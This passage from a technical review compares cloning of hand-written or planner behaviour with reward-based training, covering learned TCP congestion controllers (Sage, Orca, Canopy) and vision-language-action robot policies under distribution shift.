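Yen and colleagues built Sage to learn a policy from these rules that would outperform them. They first recorded 13 rules available for Linux running in more than 1,000 emulated networks, where real Linux code sent real packets over artificial links. The logs contain over 60 million data points.

Some of the networks had one flow and constant capacity, between 12 and 192 Mbps, with round-trip times of 10 to 160 ms and buffers of half to 16 times the bandwidth-delay product. In others, the capacity changed during the run to a quarter, half, double or four times its initial value. In the multi-flow networks, a flow controlled by the rule joined a link that a Cubic flow was already using, and the two competed for two minutes.

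At each time step the log contains a state, an action and a reward. The state is a list of 69 numbers, mostly averages, minima and maxima of delay, throughput and loss over short, medium and long periods. The action is the new window divided by the old one. Using a ratio lets rules with very different mechanisms share one format, and an increase of 5% means the same for a window of 40 packets as for one of 4,000. When the flow is alone, the reward is

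R₁ = (delivery rate − ξ · loss rate)^κ / delay

where ξ sets the penalty for loss and κ the importance of throughput relative to delay. When a Cubic flow is present, it is

R₂ = exp(−8(x − 1)²)

where x is the flow's delivery rate divided by its fair share. An exact fair share earns 1, half of it earns 0.14, and taking double or nothing earns almost zero.

Training then uses only these logs, which makes it offline reinforcement learning. One neural network, the critic, learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A second network is the policy, and training adjusts it to maximise

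Σ exp(A(s, a)) · log π(a | s)

over the logged pairs. A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the average Q of the actions the policy would itself choose in that state. If every weight exp(A) were 1, this would be ordinary cloning with the log-loss. With the weights, an action that the critic rates 1 above the policy's average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action rated 1 below counts 0.37 times as much.

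Yen and colleagues stress that Sage does not try to mimic the existing rules, but this part of its training is a weighted form of cloning. It raises the probability of logged actions only. This helps because a critic trained on logs can badly overrate actions that no rule ever tried, and a policy that simply picked the action with the highest Q would tend to choose them.

### Clones, online training and hybrids

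Yen and colleagues trained several rivals to find out which parts of this procedure mattered. Four were clones trained without a reward, using the same inputs as Sage and for the same length of time. The first copied all 13 rules. The second copied only the best rule for single-flow networks and the best for multi-flow networks, and the third copied the top three for each. The fourth copied, in each network, only the rules that had won there.

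Another rival, OnlineRL, had Sage's inputs, rewards, training networks and training time, but it practised in the networks instead of learning from logs.

Two more came from earlier research. Orca, by the same three researchers, keeps Cubic running and trains a policy on reward to correct it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula as

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

where the policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1 at regular intervals. The policy can therefore shrink Cubic's window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold, while Cubic makes the finer adjustments in between. Indigo is an imitation learner whose teacher is an oracle, a controller that approximates the ideal window from knowledge of the network. An oracle of this kind has privileged information, and someone has to know the network well enough to construct it. Since neither system had originally trained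 for competition with Cubic, Yen and colleagues also retrained both with multi-flow networks.

| Policy | Training | Wins, single-flow | Wins, multi-flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | Logs of 13 rules, with rewards | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| Clone | All 13 rules | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Clone | Top three rules for each kind of network | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Clone | Top rule for each kind of network | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| Clone | Winning rules in each network | 5.3% | 0.0% |
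| OnlineRL | Sage's rewards, with practice | 4.1% | 50.0% |
| Orca | Reward, correcting Cubic | 33.5% | 18.0% |
| Orca, retrained | Sage's rewards and networks | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Indigo | Copying an oracle | 32.5% | 1.4% |
| Indigo, retrained | Multi-flow networks added | 14.8% | 19.0% |

The table leaves out four other learned controllers that took part. The single-flow score is throughput squared divided by delay, and the multi-flow score is the distance from a fair share. Each run counts as four separate periods, and several policies can win the same period.

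Sage is the only policy that does well both alone and in competition with Cubic, although OnlineRL beats it by ten points in competition. Yen and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning has serious trouble with large, varied sets of networks and settles on a lopsided policy. OnlineRL's 4.1% when alone supports this, but it may have needed more than the seven days of training that both policies had. They give a day-by-day curve for Sage but not for OnlineRL.

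Orca got worse in both columns after retraining, even though its inventors retrained it on the test's networks and rewards. Indigo improved against Cubic but lost more than half of its single-flow wins. In these experiments, wider training often improved a policy in one setting and weakened it in another, or weakened it generally.

A winning rate also depends on which other controllers are competing. Sage's single-flow rate was 48.6% against six hand-written, delay-based rules that were not in this contest, although its behaviour had not changed. The table also leaves out the 13 rules, so it can't show how far each clone fell behind the rules it imitated.

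### Why the clones did badly

The contest used the same networks in which Yen and colleagues had recorded the rules, so a change in environment can't explain the clones' low scores. Nor do those scores show how clones cope with new networks. Yen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is self-induced shift, which is common in congestion control because a controller's actions strongly affect what it measures next. The second is that the teachers contradict one another.

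To examine the first explanation, they chose one network from the logs, in which capacity steps from 24 to 96 Mbps, and ran three controllers in it for 30 seconds:

| Controller | Average throughput | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1.2 Mbps | 43.2 ms |
| Vegas | 36.1 Mbps | 76.1 ms |
| Sage | 54.8 Mbps | 69.5 ms |

The clone was hardly sending at all before or after the step in capacity, so the step did not cause its failure. It averaged 1.2 Mbps over 30 seconds, a total of 36 megabits, which the link could have carried in a second and a half even at its lower capacity.

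Yen and colleagues then measured how far each controller had strayed from the logs. They combined each state, the action taken in it and the next state into one vector, and found the closest vector in the logs by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Vegas stayed very close to the logs for most of the run, as expected, because the logs include its own behaviour. For the clone, 65% of the vectors lay within 0.2 of the logs, while for Sage the same share lay within 0.45.

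Both learned policies moved away from the recorded data, but Sage moved further and performed far better. Distance from the logs therefore doesn't by itself explain the clone's collapse. Cosine distance is also a crude measure, because it compares only the directions of vectors. If every number in a state were ten times its logged value, the distance would be zero.

Sage's results also weigh against self-induced shift as the whole explanation, because Sage, like the clones, learned only from logs and had no practice in its own states. OnlineRL did have that practice and still won only 4.1% of the single-flow periods. Sage differs from the clone of all 13 rules mainly in that its training weighted the logged actions by their estimated value. This weighting helps directly when the teachers contradict each other, and it may help indirectly with self-induced shift, since the critic learns which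 logged actions lead back to good states.

In the earlier example, with a window of 120 packets, a clone trained on squared error would output something between Cubic's increase and Vegas's cut. A clone trained on log-likelihood, as these were, can learn that both actions are plausible and choose between them at random. Either clone may fail to follow one rule long enough to benefit from it. Sage gives more weight to whichever action led to more reward in similar circumstances, and its long-period measurements help to tell those circumstances apart. Yen and colleagues found that a version of Sage with only long-period statistics competed much better with Cubic than versions with only short- or medium-period ones, and that its internal representation separated the multi-flow networks more clearly.

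The clones' scores partly fit this account. Against Cubic, the winning rate falls from 20.2% to 2.4% to zero as the number of teachers grows. In the single-flow networks, however, the clone of the top three rules beats the clone of the top rule alone. The clone trained only on each network's winning rules also did poorly. Its teachers still changed from one network to the next, so it had to infer the kind of network from its measurements.

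Sage performed better when it learned from a more varied set of rules. Yen and colleagues retrained one version on logs of Vegas and Cubic alone and another on logs of the four best rules for each kind of network, keeping the amount of data the same. Both performed worse than the version trained on all 13 rules. This suggests that bad examples help a learner that is trained with their rewards but harm one that copies all examples equally.

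A missing experiment, cloning Vegas alone, would separate the two explanations better than any of these. That clone would have no contradictory teachers, so if it also fell to 1.2 Mbps in the step test, the likely cause would be self-induced shift or a poor fit. The clones' inputs may have added another problem because they include the previous action. In a log, the previous action is often a good guide to the next one, but it doesn't help a clone that has already set the window badly.

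### Networks outside the logs

Yen and colleagues ran separate tests under new conditions. They sent ten-second flows between servers in 16 American cities and 13 locations abroad, with minimum round-trip times from 7 to 237 ms, some longer than any in training. They also emulated 23 recorded cellular links, whose capacity varies constantly. On the cellular links, Sage had about half the average delay of BBR2, a rule that sets its rate from estimates of the path's capacity and minimum round-trip time. Between continents, Sage used about 20% more of the available capacity than BBR2 and reached 1.4 times Orca's throughput at a similar delay.

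These tests show that Sage could work outside the emulated networks, but they don't compare it with its clones there. The plots omit controllers that performed badly, and Yen and colleagues discuss results only for Sage, the hand-written rules and Orca. The cause of a result on a live path is also unclear. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, object to similar live tests of Orca because its single flow may not have met any congestion.

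Mazilu and colleagues retested the published models on emulated networks that they fully controlled. In the hardest test, one flow ran for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds, the capacity changed to a random value between 1 and 100 Mbps, and the round-trip time without queueing changed to a random value between 20 and 200 ms. They repeated this test 50 times. Cubic achieved the highest throughput, with BBRv3, a successor of BBR2, slightly behind. Astraea, a reward-trained controller, used less than half of the available capacity. Orca also did badly, and Sage came last.

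Sage's training logs covered little of this. They include sudden changes in capacity, but only by four fixed factors, and the round-trip time of the empty path stayed constant during each run. The test also went outside the recorded ranges in several ways at once. Sage's training covered buffers from half to 16 times the bandwidth-delay product. The test's buffer held 638 kilobytes throughout, which is about 255 times that product at 1 Mbps and 20 ms, and about a quarter of it at 100 Mbps and 200 ms.

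In two-flow tests, Mazilu and colleagues found Sage erratic when the buffer was a fifth of the bandwidth-delay product. It shared the link unevenly with another Sage flow on several paths, and its share against Cubic varied greatly between runs. With larger buffers, inside the training range, it gradually gave up most of the link to Cubic. They reproduced the even split that Yen and colleagues had shown for one network, but it did not hold across the wider set of networks. Training should have discouraged Sage from yielding to Cubic, since R₂ gives almost no reward to a flow that yields everything. New network settings alone therefore can't explain the failure.

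Hand-written rules also performed poorly in some conditions. Another test kept the round trip at 100 ms, varied capacity as before, and dropped up to 5% of packets at random. Cubic treated these losses as congestion and kept its rate low. BBRv3 also slowed sharply, because the losses exceeded its built-in 2% limit. The random losses had little effect on Sage, Orca and Astraea, which did slightly better than in the first test.

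### Canopy and adversarial bandwidth

A later test was more favourable to learned controllers. It included Orca and Canopy, a controller that Yang and colleagues built from Orca and first called C3. They had found that random errors of up to 5% in measured delay could make Orca keep its window far too small. On another link, without added errors, Cubic computed a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50, leaving most of the capacity idle.

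Canopy adds hand-written requirements to Orca's training. One version must not increase the window after a period of high queuing delay, nor reduce it after a period of low delay. Another must not change the window by more than 1% when the measured delay changes by up to 5%. At each training step, a program called a verifier takes a whole range of possible delays and computes bounds on the windows that the policy could choose. The part of that output range that satisfies the requirement becomes an extra reward:

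total reward = (1 − λ) · Orca's reward + λ · verifier's reward

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments. The engineers' knowledge thus enters through the reward, with no teacher to copy. Training does not guarantee the requirements everywhere. The verifier could prove the 1% requirement for Canopy at between 44% and 70% of time steps, compared with under 5% for Orca.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested both systems and four hand-written rules against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to lower the controller's utilisation, the share of capacity it uses. The adversary observes the network and sets the next capacity, between 1 and 96 Mbps. A limit on the average size of the changes keeps it from jumping constantly between the extremes. The adversary is also penalised when queuing delay falls below its usual level, because a controller can reduce delay by sending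 less, and Chen and colleagues did not want to count that as damage.

They trained one adversary against each controller, kept each adversary's most damaging capacity trace and replayed it against all six controllers. The baseline was each controller's utilisation on random traces with the same limits.

| Controller | Random traces | Worst of six adversarial traces | Fall in points | Relative drop | Fall on its own adversary's trace |
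|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 | −8% | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 | −13% | 10.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 | −26% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 | −19% | 15.1 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 | −20% | 7.7 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 | −35% | 10.2 |

Illinois combines loss and delay signals. LP is designed to give way to other traffic, which accounts for some of its loss.

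Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust. On the worst traces, Canopy and Orca have the smallest falls and the highest remaining utilisation, although Illinois is only about three points behind Orca. The last column is less clear because Cubic lost less than Orca when each ran on the trace designed against it. Cubic's much larger fall comes from the trace designed against Vegas. For four of the six controllers, a trace made for another controller did more damage than their own, so the adversaries had not found the worst conditions available, and a stronger search could change the ranking.

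Chen and colleagues first suspected that learned controllers adjust their windows more smoothly than hand-written ones, but they measured the opposite. On the same trace, Orca's window changed about 36 times as much from step to step as Cubic's. In the example they plot, Orca's window also followed the capacity more closely, while Cubic's fixed growth pattern lagged behind.

### Why the two retests disagree

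Only Orca and Cubic appear in both retests, since Mazilu and colleagues did not test Canopy and Chen and colleagues did not test Sage. For these two, the most important difference between the retests is probably the length of the path. The link delay stayed at 10 ms in the CCLab experiment, while Mazilu and colleagues changed the empty path's round-trip time every ten seconds.

Orca compares delay with the shortest round trip it has measured. If that minimum is 20 ms and the path then lengthens to 200 ms with no packets waiting, Orca cannot distinguish the change from a 180 ms queue on the original path, so it slows down on an empty link. Mazilu and colleagues saw Orca's rate collapse after such a jump. Cubic does not use the minimum round trip, so an outdated value does not affect it. Canopy might have the same problem as Orca, or a worse one, because its first requirement forbids growth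 whenever measured queuing delay stays high, but neither retest checked this.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem, in which an adversary falsified the minimum round-trip time that each controller received by up to 50%. Utilisation fell by about 3 percentage points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR, the original version of BBR2. Orca tolerated a moderately wrong minimum better than two hand-written rules that depend on it. The error is larger after a jump from 20 to 200 ms, when the remembered minimum is only a tenth of the correct value.

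Delay can't explain the whole disagreement. When Mazilu and colleagues kept the round-trip time fixed and added random loss, the learned controllers improved only slightly. Other differences between the experiments may also matter. At a 100 ms round trip, feedback on a controller's actions arrives much later than on CCLab's short path. CCLab also used a moderate buffer, twice the bandwidth-delay product, and reported each controller's drop from its own baseline, whereas Mazilu and colleagues compared throughput directly.

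The conclusion also depends on which hand-written rules are tested. BBRv3 uses the minimum round-trip time, which it has a special phase for remeasuring, and it coped well with changing paths, so relying on delay doesn't necessarily make a controller fail when paths change. Mazilu and colleagues did not include Vegas, one of Sage's teachers, in their test. If Vegas had failed in the same way as Sage, the weakness might have come from the teachers, but if it had coped, the learning would be the more likely cause.

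Training on difficult conditions can fix some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues continued training Orca on a mix with 20% adversarial traces, which raised its utilisation on the adversarial trace from 85.5% to 91.7%. Utilisation on random traces fell from 95.6%, but it is unclear how far, because they report 94.7% in one table and 90.8% in another. With 80% adversarial traces in the mix, utilisation on random traces fell to 34%.

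### Choosing among rules while the connection runs

*Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) runs the original rules inside Linux and learns which one to apply, rather than learning to imitate them. Every 10 milliseconds, it uses recent measurements to predict the reward of each available rule and selects one, with some preference for rules whose results are still uncertain. The reward is similar to Sage's R₁. When Mutant switches rules, the new rule starts from the old one's congestion window, and Mutant saves the old rule's internal state in case it selects that rule again.

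Mutant switches between existing rules and runs them directly, which removes copying errors because Vegas's action comes from Vegas itself. Contradictions between rules also matter less, because only one rule is in control at a time. However, Mutant can only do what one of its rules would do next, whereas Orca and Sage can choose other window sizes. Rapid switching can still produce behaviour that no single rule would show.

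Pappone and colleagues report that Mutant matched or outperformed Sage, Orca and Indigo on connections within and between continents. Its delay was 3.6% below the average for those three and a fourth learned controller, Antelope, and its throughput remained high. However, Mutant had an advantage because, before each test, a selection procedure tried 11 rules on the same network and kept the best ones, while Sage used a model trained in advance. The result shows the value of adapting to a network on the spot, but is weaker evidence of how Mutant would perform if the path changed after the selection.

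The number of rules affected Mutant differently than Sage. Mutant's share of best rewards peaked at 71% with six rules and was 43% with all eleven. Sage learned offline from logs of 13 rules, but Mutant has to try its options on a live connection, where every poor choice reduces throughput. Mutant also makes a decision every 10 ms, and many Internet round trips take longer than that, so it often receives a reward before the effects of its latest choice can be observed.

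## Robot pick-and-place: copying a motion planner against learning by trial

Hand-written software can pick up an object and put it somewhere else fairly easily if it is given the exact position of everything. A motion planner takes the arm's current joint angles and a target pose for the gripper, and calculates a path that the joints can follow. A robot that gets only a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" has to find the target itself. For this situation, engineers build vision-language-action models by taking a network trained on images and text from the Internet and training it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements.

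In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision-language-action model in two ways, by cloning a motion planner and by reinforcement learning, and compared the results under 15 kinds of imposed distribution shift.

### The model, the planner and the reward

The model, OpenVLA, combines two image encoders with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. At each step it receives the instruction and one camera image, and outputs a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. It has no memory of earlier images. Because a language model can only output tokens, the units of its vocabulary, OpenVLA divides the range of each movement command into 256 intervals and uses one token for each interval. Cloning then works like ordinary language-model training, with the planner's actions as the tokens to predict.

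In each training episode, a simulated arm has to put one of 16 objects on a yellow plate. The simulator picks one of 16 table surfaces and varies the positions of the object and the plate. The demonstrations come from MPLib, an open-source planning library. It finds a path close to a screw motion (a turn combined with a slide along the same axis), then times it to be as fast as the joints allow.

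The planner's recordings contained pauses, and clones trained on them often got stuck, probably because a clone without memory sees the same image after pausing and so pauses again. Liu and colleagues removed every action with almost no movement, about a third of the total, and clones trained on the rest got stuck much less often.

The reward is sparse. The policy earns 0.1 for grasping the right object and holding on to it, and 1.0 for placing it successfully. Liu and colleagues trained with PPO after it outperformed GRPO and DPO, two algorithms common in language-model training. Their recipe has three main parts:

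- The policy and the critic share one network. A separate critic achieved similar rewards but trained 35% more slowly and needed 83% more memory.
- Before reward training, the model warms up on 140 demonstrations, some from the planner and some from Octo, a smaller robot model. This halves the number of steps needed.
- Each batch of experience serves for a single round of updates, since further rounds took longer without improving the result.

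With these choices, reward training took about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

To make the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues trained clones on between a few hundred and 64,000 demonstrations. Performance levelled off at about 16,000, both under training conditions and with unseen objects and tables, so they compared that clone with the reward-trained policy. On unseen objects and tables, the reward-trained policy overtook the clone after about 0.4 million steps of practice and finished 42.6% better. That figure is presumably a relative improvement, because the gap for unseen objects on familiar tables was 26 percentage points.

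### Fifteen changes of conditions

The success rates below come from the paper's appendix.

| Test | Clone | Reward-trained | Clone's relative drop | Reward-trained policy's relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| **Vision** | | | | |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | −8% | −10% |
| Faint texture over objects and arm | 71.9% | 83.3% | −8% | −11% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | −29% | −33% |
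| Faint texture over the whole image | 70.8% | 85.4% | −9% | −9% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | −35% | −29% |
| **Semantics** | | | | |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | −42% | −24% |
| Unseen receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | −21% | −20% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | −14% | −5% |
| Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5% | 75.0% | −21% | −20% |
| Choice of two unseen objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | −62% | −38% |
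| Extra receptacle as a distraction | 67.2% | 81.2% | −14% | −13% |
| Choice of two unseen receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% | −41% | −36% |
| **Execution** | | | | |
| Object and plate in new positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | −27% | −14% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | −57% | −15% |
| Object moves during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% | −63% | −21% |

The reward-trained policy was almost 16 points ahead under training conditions, although Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable there. It also had the higher success rate in all 15 tests. The paper reports parity on vision, but the policies match only in their relative drop, which averages 18% for both. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training taught the model to handle more visual variety than the 16 training tables provided.

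On the semantic tests, success fell by an average of 31% for the cloned policy and 22% for the reward-trained policy. The difference comes mainly from the two tests with unseen objects and the one with new wording. On the other four, success fell by similar proportions for both policies.

The two methods differ by far the most under changes in execution, where success fell by an average of 49% for the clone and 17% for the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Changing the arm's starting pose cut the clone's success rate by more than half, even though the objects, table and instruction were all familiar.

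### Where the clone goes wrong

Liu and colleagues suspect that, through trial and error, the reward-trained policy learned a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. But the grasp rates in the appendix suggest that much of the difference between the policies arises after the grasp. With unseen objects, the clone achieved a grasp in 81.8% of episodes and the reward-trained policy in 87.5%. Only 55% of the clone's grasps led to a successful placement, compared with 82% for the reward-trained policy.

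The recorded episodes fit this. When the clone held an object it had not seen in training, it kept trying to grasp it and never moved on to the plate. The planner's recordings show only familiar objects being lifted, so the clone may not have recognised that its grip on this one was secure. Under strong visual disturbance, it repeatedly dropped the object straight after grasping it, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a failure to locate the plate.

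In the execution tests, when the object jumped to a new position at the fifth step, the cloned policy grasped it in 57.3% of episodes, compared with 89.1% for the reward-trained policy. The cloned policy often carried on despite being in the wrong place, while the reward-trained policy corrected its course and tried again after a failed grasp.

The clone plausibly relied on the arm's pose. In the planner's recordings, an arm halfway along its path already points towards the object, so its pose predicts the next movement almost as well as the object's position does. Relying on pose stops working once the object moves or the arm starts from an unusual pose. The clone can't have been following a remembered plan, because it sees only the current image.

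Plots of the training data support this explanation. The planner's paths lie in a narrow band, while the reward-trained policy's attempts cover more of the workspace and many more gripper orientations. Liu and colleagues consider this wider coverage the key to the policy's results on execution.

### What the comparison isolates

The two policies differ in more than their training signal. The warm-up on 140 demonstrations probably matters little to the final result, since Liu and colleagues found that PPO reached similar rewards without it, only more slowly. But even without the warm-up, reward training started from OpenVLA, which had already learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations. The experiment therefore compares two ways of further training an imitation-trained model, and does not show what reward training would achieve from scratch.

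The amount of experience doesn't explain the gap well either. The chosen clone learned from about 315,000 steps, a quarter of the roughly 1.26 million in the full set of 64,000 demonstrations. The reward-trained policy overtook it after 400,000 steps, which is not many more. Training the clone on the full set brought no further improvement, presumably because the planner kept producing the same kinds of paths.

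The remaining explanations are the reward and the more varied states that the policy encountered while practising. DAgger, with the planner labelling the states the clone reaches, would help to separate them, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. In the experiment by Marangola and colleagues described earlier, a DAgger-style copy still lost much more performance than a reward-trained policy when conditions changed, which suggests that practice alone may not make a copy as robust.

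The planner's scores are also missing. If the planner reads exact positions from the simulator, new tables and textures can't affect it, so the clone's entire loss in the vision tests comes from copying. When the object moves, the planner's success depends on whether it recalculates its path. If it finished the old path instead, it would fail too, and part of the clone's 63% drop would come from the planner.

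*ExpertGen* (2026) reports similar differences when random forces act on the gripper. The success rate of a diffusion policy, which learns by imitation, fell by 80, 29 and 33 percentage points on three tasks. With residual reinforcement learning, which learns only a correction, it fell by 38, 0 and 18 points on the same tasks.

### A stronger clone, and ways of adding a reward

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the experiment with a clone that scored higher than the original in every category. The new clone trained on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopped after 7,500 updates instead of 60,000. Some of the weakness that Liu and colleagues measured therefore came from training the clone for too long.

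Poyarkov and colleagues also tested three ways of combining imitation with a reward. The first continued training the clone with PPO alone. The other two started from the warmed-up model and added an imitation loss, with weight β, to PPO's loss. In one version, the imitation loss penalised differences from the clone's action probabilities in the states that the new policy reached. In the other, it was the ordinary cloning loss on the planner's recordings. β stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then fell to zero by step 300,000, after which training used only the reward.

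| Policy | Steps of practice | Training conditions | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| PPO, starting from the clone | 1 million | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO, penalty for leaving the clone | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| PPO, cloning loss on planner data | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% |

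The better clone almost matches the fully trained PPO policy on vision, where its relative drop is smaller (10% against 17%), but it is still 36 points behind on execution. The visual part of the original gap therefore depended heavily on how well the clone was trained, but the execution part did not.

Starting PPO from the clone gave the best vision score in the table but only 51% on execution. Plain PPO, which was trained on far fewer planner paths, reached 67% on execution with the same amount of practice. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that has closely fitted the planner's behaviour is harder to change through reward alone. The two policies with a temporary imitation term avoided this problem and came close to the final PPO policy with half the practice.

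These results come from only one or two training runs per method. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the penalty version averaged 52% across the changed conditions, worse than the 64% of PPO without any imitation term. A weak push towards the clone is unlikely to do more harm than no push, so variation between runs may be large.

*Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) uses a related loss to train small policies. The student learns from a reward with PPO, while a second term pulls its average action towards that of its teacher, a large vision-language-action model. On a cube-picking task, the teachers succeeded in under 10% of episodes, and the student reached about 80%. PPO alone reached a similar success rate but learned more slowly and less steadily. When only success earned a reward, PPO failed on most of the six tasks the teachers had trained on, while the student succeeded.

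A small change of camera angle reduced one teacher's success rate at pushing a cube from 67% to zero and the other's from 27% to 4.5%. Students trained with the new view still learned the task better than PPO alone. This shows that a teacher can give useful hints in conditions where it fails by itself, for example if it moves the right way and makes its mistake at the end. It doesn't show that the students were robust to a change of camera, because they trained with the camera already moved.

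Bad hints can also do harm. In two tasks that required a tool, the teachers moved the cube directly instead. When the reward required the tool, the student did worse with the imitation term than with PPO alone.

Reward training adds much less when the imitation stage is already broad. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), it raised success from 70.8% to 73.7% in the simulator used for practice, and from 25.7% to 26.6% on a separate test with moving objects, which did not appear in reward training. The second gain is much smaller than the 46-point difference that Liu and colleagues measured when an object moved.

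### Planner recordings with mistakes and recoveries

If the problem is that the planner's paths cover only a narrow band, the arm can be pushed outside that band deliberately. DART does this by adding noise to the actions of the teacher, here the planner, while recording the actions it intended. The arm drifts off course, and the recorded actions show how to correct it. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces a series of such methods and cites theoretical work showing that noise in the teacher's actions can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

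Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Support2Sim*, applied DART to a scripted controller that moves objects in simulated scenes. The script replans from the simulator's exact state and retries failed grasps. They recorded 3,000 successful demonstrations per task, adding noise to the arm's movements in every second one. Clones trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 91.0% of episodes on average over four tasks. The starting positions were new but came from the same range as in training, and the clones received exact object positions instead of images. The result shows that a clone can copy such a controller well, but it doesn't test the kinds of shift in which OpenVLA's clone failed.

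Noise can also make the recordings harder to learn from. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines a scripted controller that moves through stages and stores which one it has reached. Suppose a disturbance pushes the arm back down after it has closed the gripper and begun to lift. The script continues lifting, but in an undisturbed recording the arm would still be closing its gripper at that height. A clone that receives only the current image is then trained to produce two different actions for nearly the same image.

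*ARSTAG* (2026) comes closest to the execution tests. It displaces the arm mid-movement, or makes a grasp fail and moves the target, and then has a scripted controller replan from there. It keeps only the successful recoveries and discards the errors, so that the clone doesn't learn to make them. These recordings would contain much of what the planner's data lacked in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They would help less with the clone that tried to grasp an object it already held, because its mistake seems to come from an unfamiliar object rather than an unfamiliar position.

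In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) injected errors into motion-planner runs on three cube tasks. They shifted or rotated a planned pose, or stopped the arm for a while, and then searched for corrections. They kept a correction only if the task succeeded when replayed with it. They then trained a second model on about 131,000 examples of errors and corrections to watch the robot and step in when necessary. This model raised the success of three vision-language-action models by up to 22.6% on average. The robot's own policy did not learn from the recoveries, so the result supports adding a supervisor more than it supports training a cloned policy on recoveries.

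Another approach needs no new recordings. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, slightly alter the robot's measured joint state in existing demonstrations. They train the policy to rejoin the original path by the end of its planned action sequence, leaving the first part free for the correction. This improved robustness on 51 simulated tasks. OpenVLA, as Liu and colleagues used it, takes no joint measurements as input and plans only one action at a time, so the method would not work on it without changes.

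The quantity of recovery data matters too. In the real-robot experiments in *RePO-VLA* (2026), people recorded 50 recoveries per task in addition to 200 normal demonstrations. With that amount, the method did not consistently beat its simpler first stage. With four times as many recoveries, its success rate on two tasks was 45 points higher than the base model's in normal conditions and 55 points higher with disturbances.

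None of these experiments uses Liu and colleagues' 15 tests to compare a reward-trained policy with a planner's clone whose training included recovery data. The experiments make it likely that such data would narrow the execution gap, but they don't show by how much.

### Rewarding different ways to succeed

A reward for success is the same however a policy achieves it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Ways to Succeed* how reward training affects the variety of a policy's behaviour and whether more variety would help when conditions change. They used π0 and π0.5, two more recent vision-language-action models, and reused Liu and colleagues' test conditions.

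During reward training, the policies' attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied. Li and colleagues also had a clone and a reward-trained version of π0 try each of 32 starting situations 256 times, then added attempts to get enough successes to compare. The reward-trained policy needed 123 attempts on average to collect 64 successes, and the clone needed 258. But with many attempts, the clone's chance of succeeding at least once nearly matched the reward-trained policy's. Much of the benefit of reward training was therefore greater reliability at things the clone could already do occasionally.

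Their method, DRIVE, adds a bonus for unusual successes. It groups attempts that share a task and starting situation, and compares them using the model's internal representations, with an allowance for differences in speed. An attempt's diversity is

d = 1 − average similarity to the other attempts in the group

The method rescales d to between 0 and 1 among the successful attempts and gives each one a bonus proportional to the rescaled value. Failures get no bonus, since there are many useless ways to fail. Giving every success the same bonus, or shuffling the bonuses among the successes, worked less well overall.

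Li and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They treat diversity as a fixed property of each state, but in training it depends on the other attempts in the group. A successful attempt also keeps its bonus at the end of the episode, so two equally successful policies can earn different totals. The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice.

On Liu and colleagues' conditions, π0 scored as follows:

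| Training of π0 | Training conditions | Changed conditions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 39.7% | 21.1% | −47% |
| Reward | 66.2% | 35.5% | −46% |
| Reward with DRIVE | 68.4% | 40.3% | −41% |

Ordinary reward training raised both scores by about two thirds and left the relative drop almost unchanged. The same happened with π0.5, where the clone lost 38% and the reward-trained policy 40%. In Liu and colleagues' result, by contrast, the reward-trained policy also lost a smaller share. The results differ possibly because Li and colleagues started reward training from the clone, the arrangement that left Poyarkov and colleagues' policy weak on execution. The averages combine all the kinds of shift, so they can't confirm this.

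DRIVE also outperformed ordinary reward training on a real two-armed robot. Over 300 trials with distracting objects, new backgrounds and different lighting, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary reward training. All three changes are visual, and the comparison didn't include a cloned policy, so the large execution gap found in the simulations has not been tested on real hardware.

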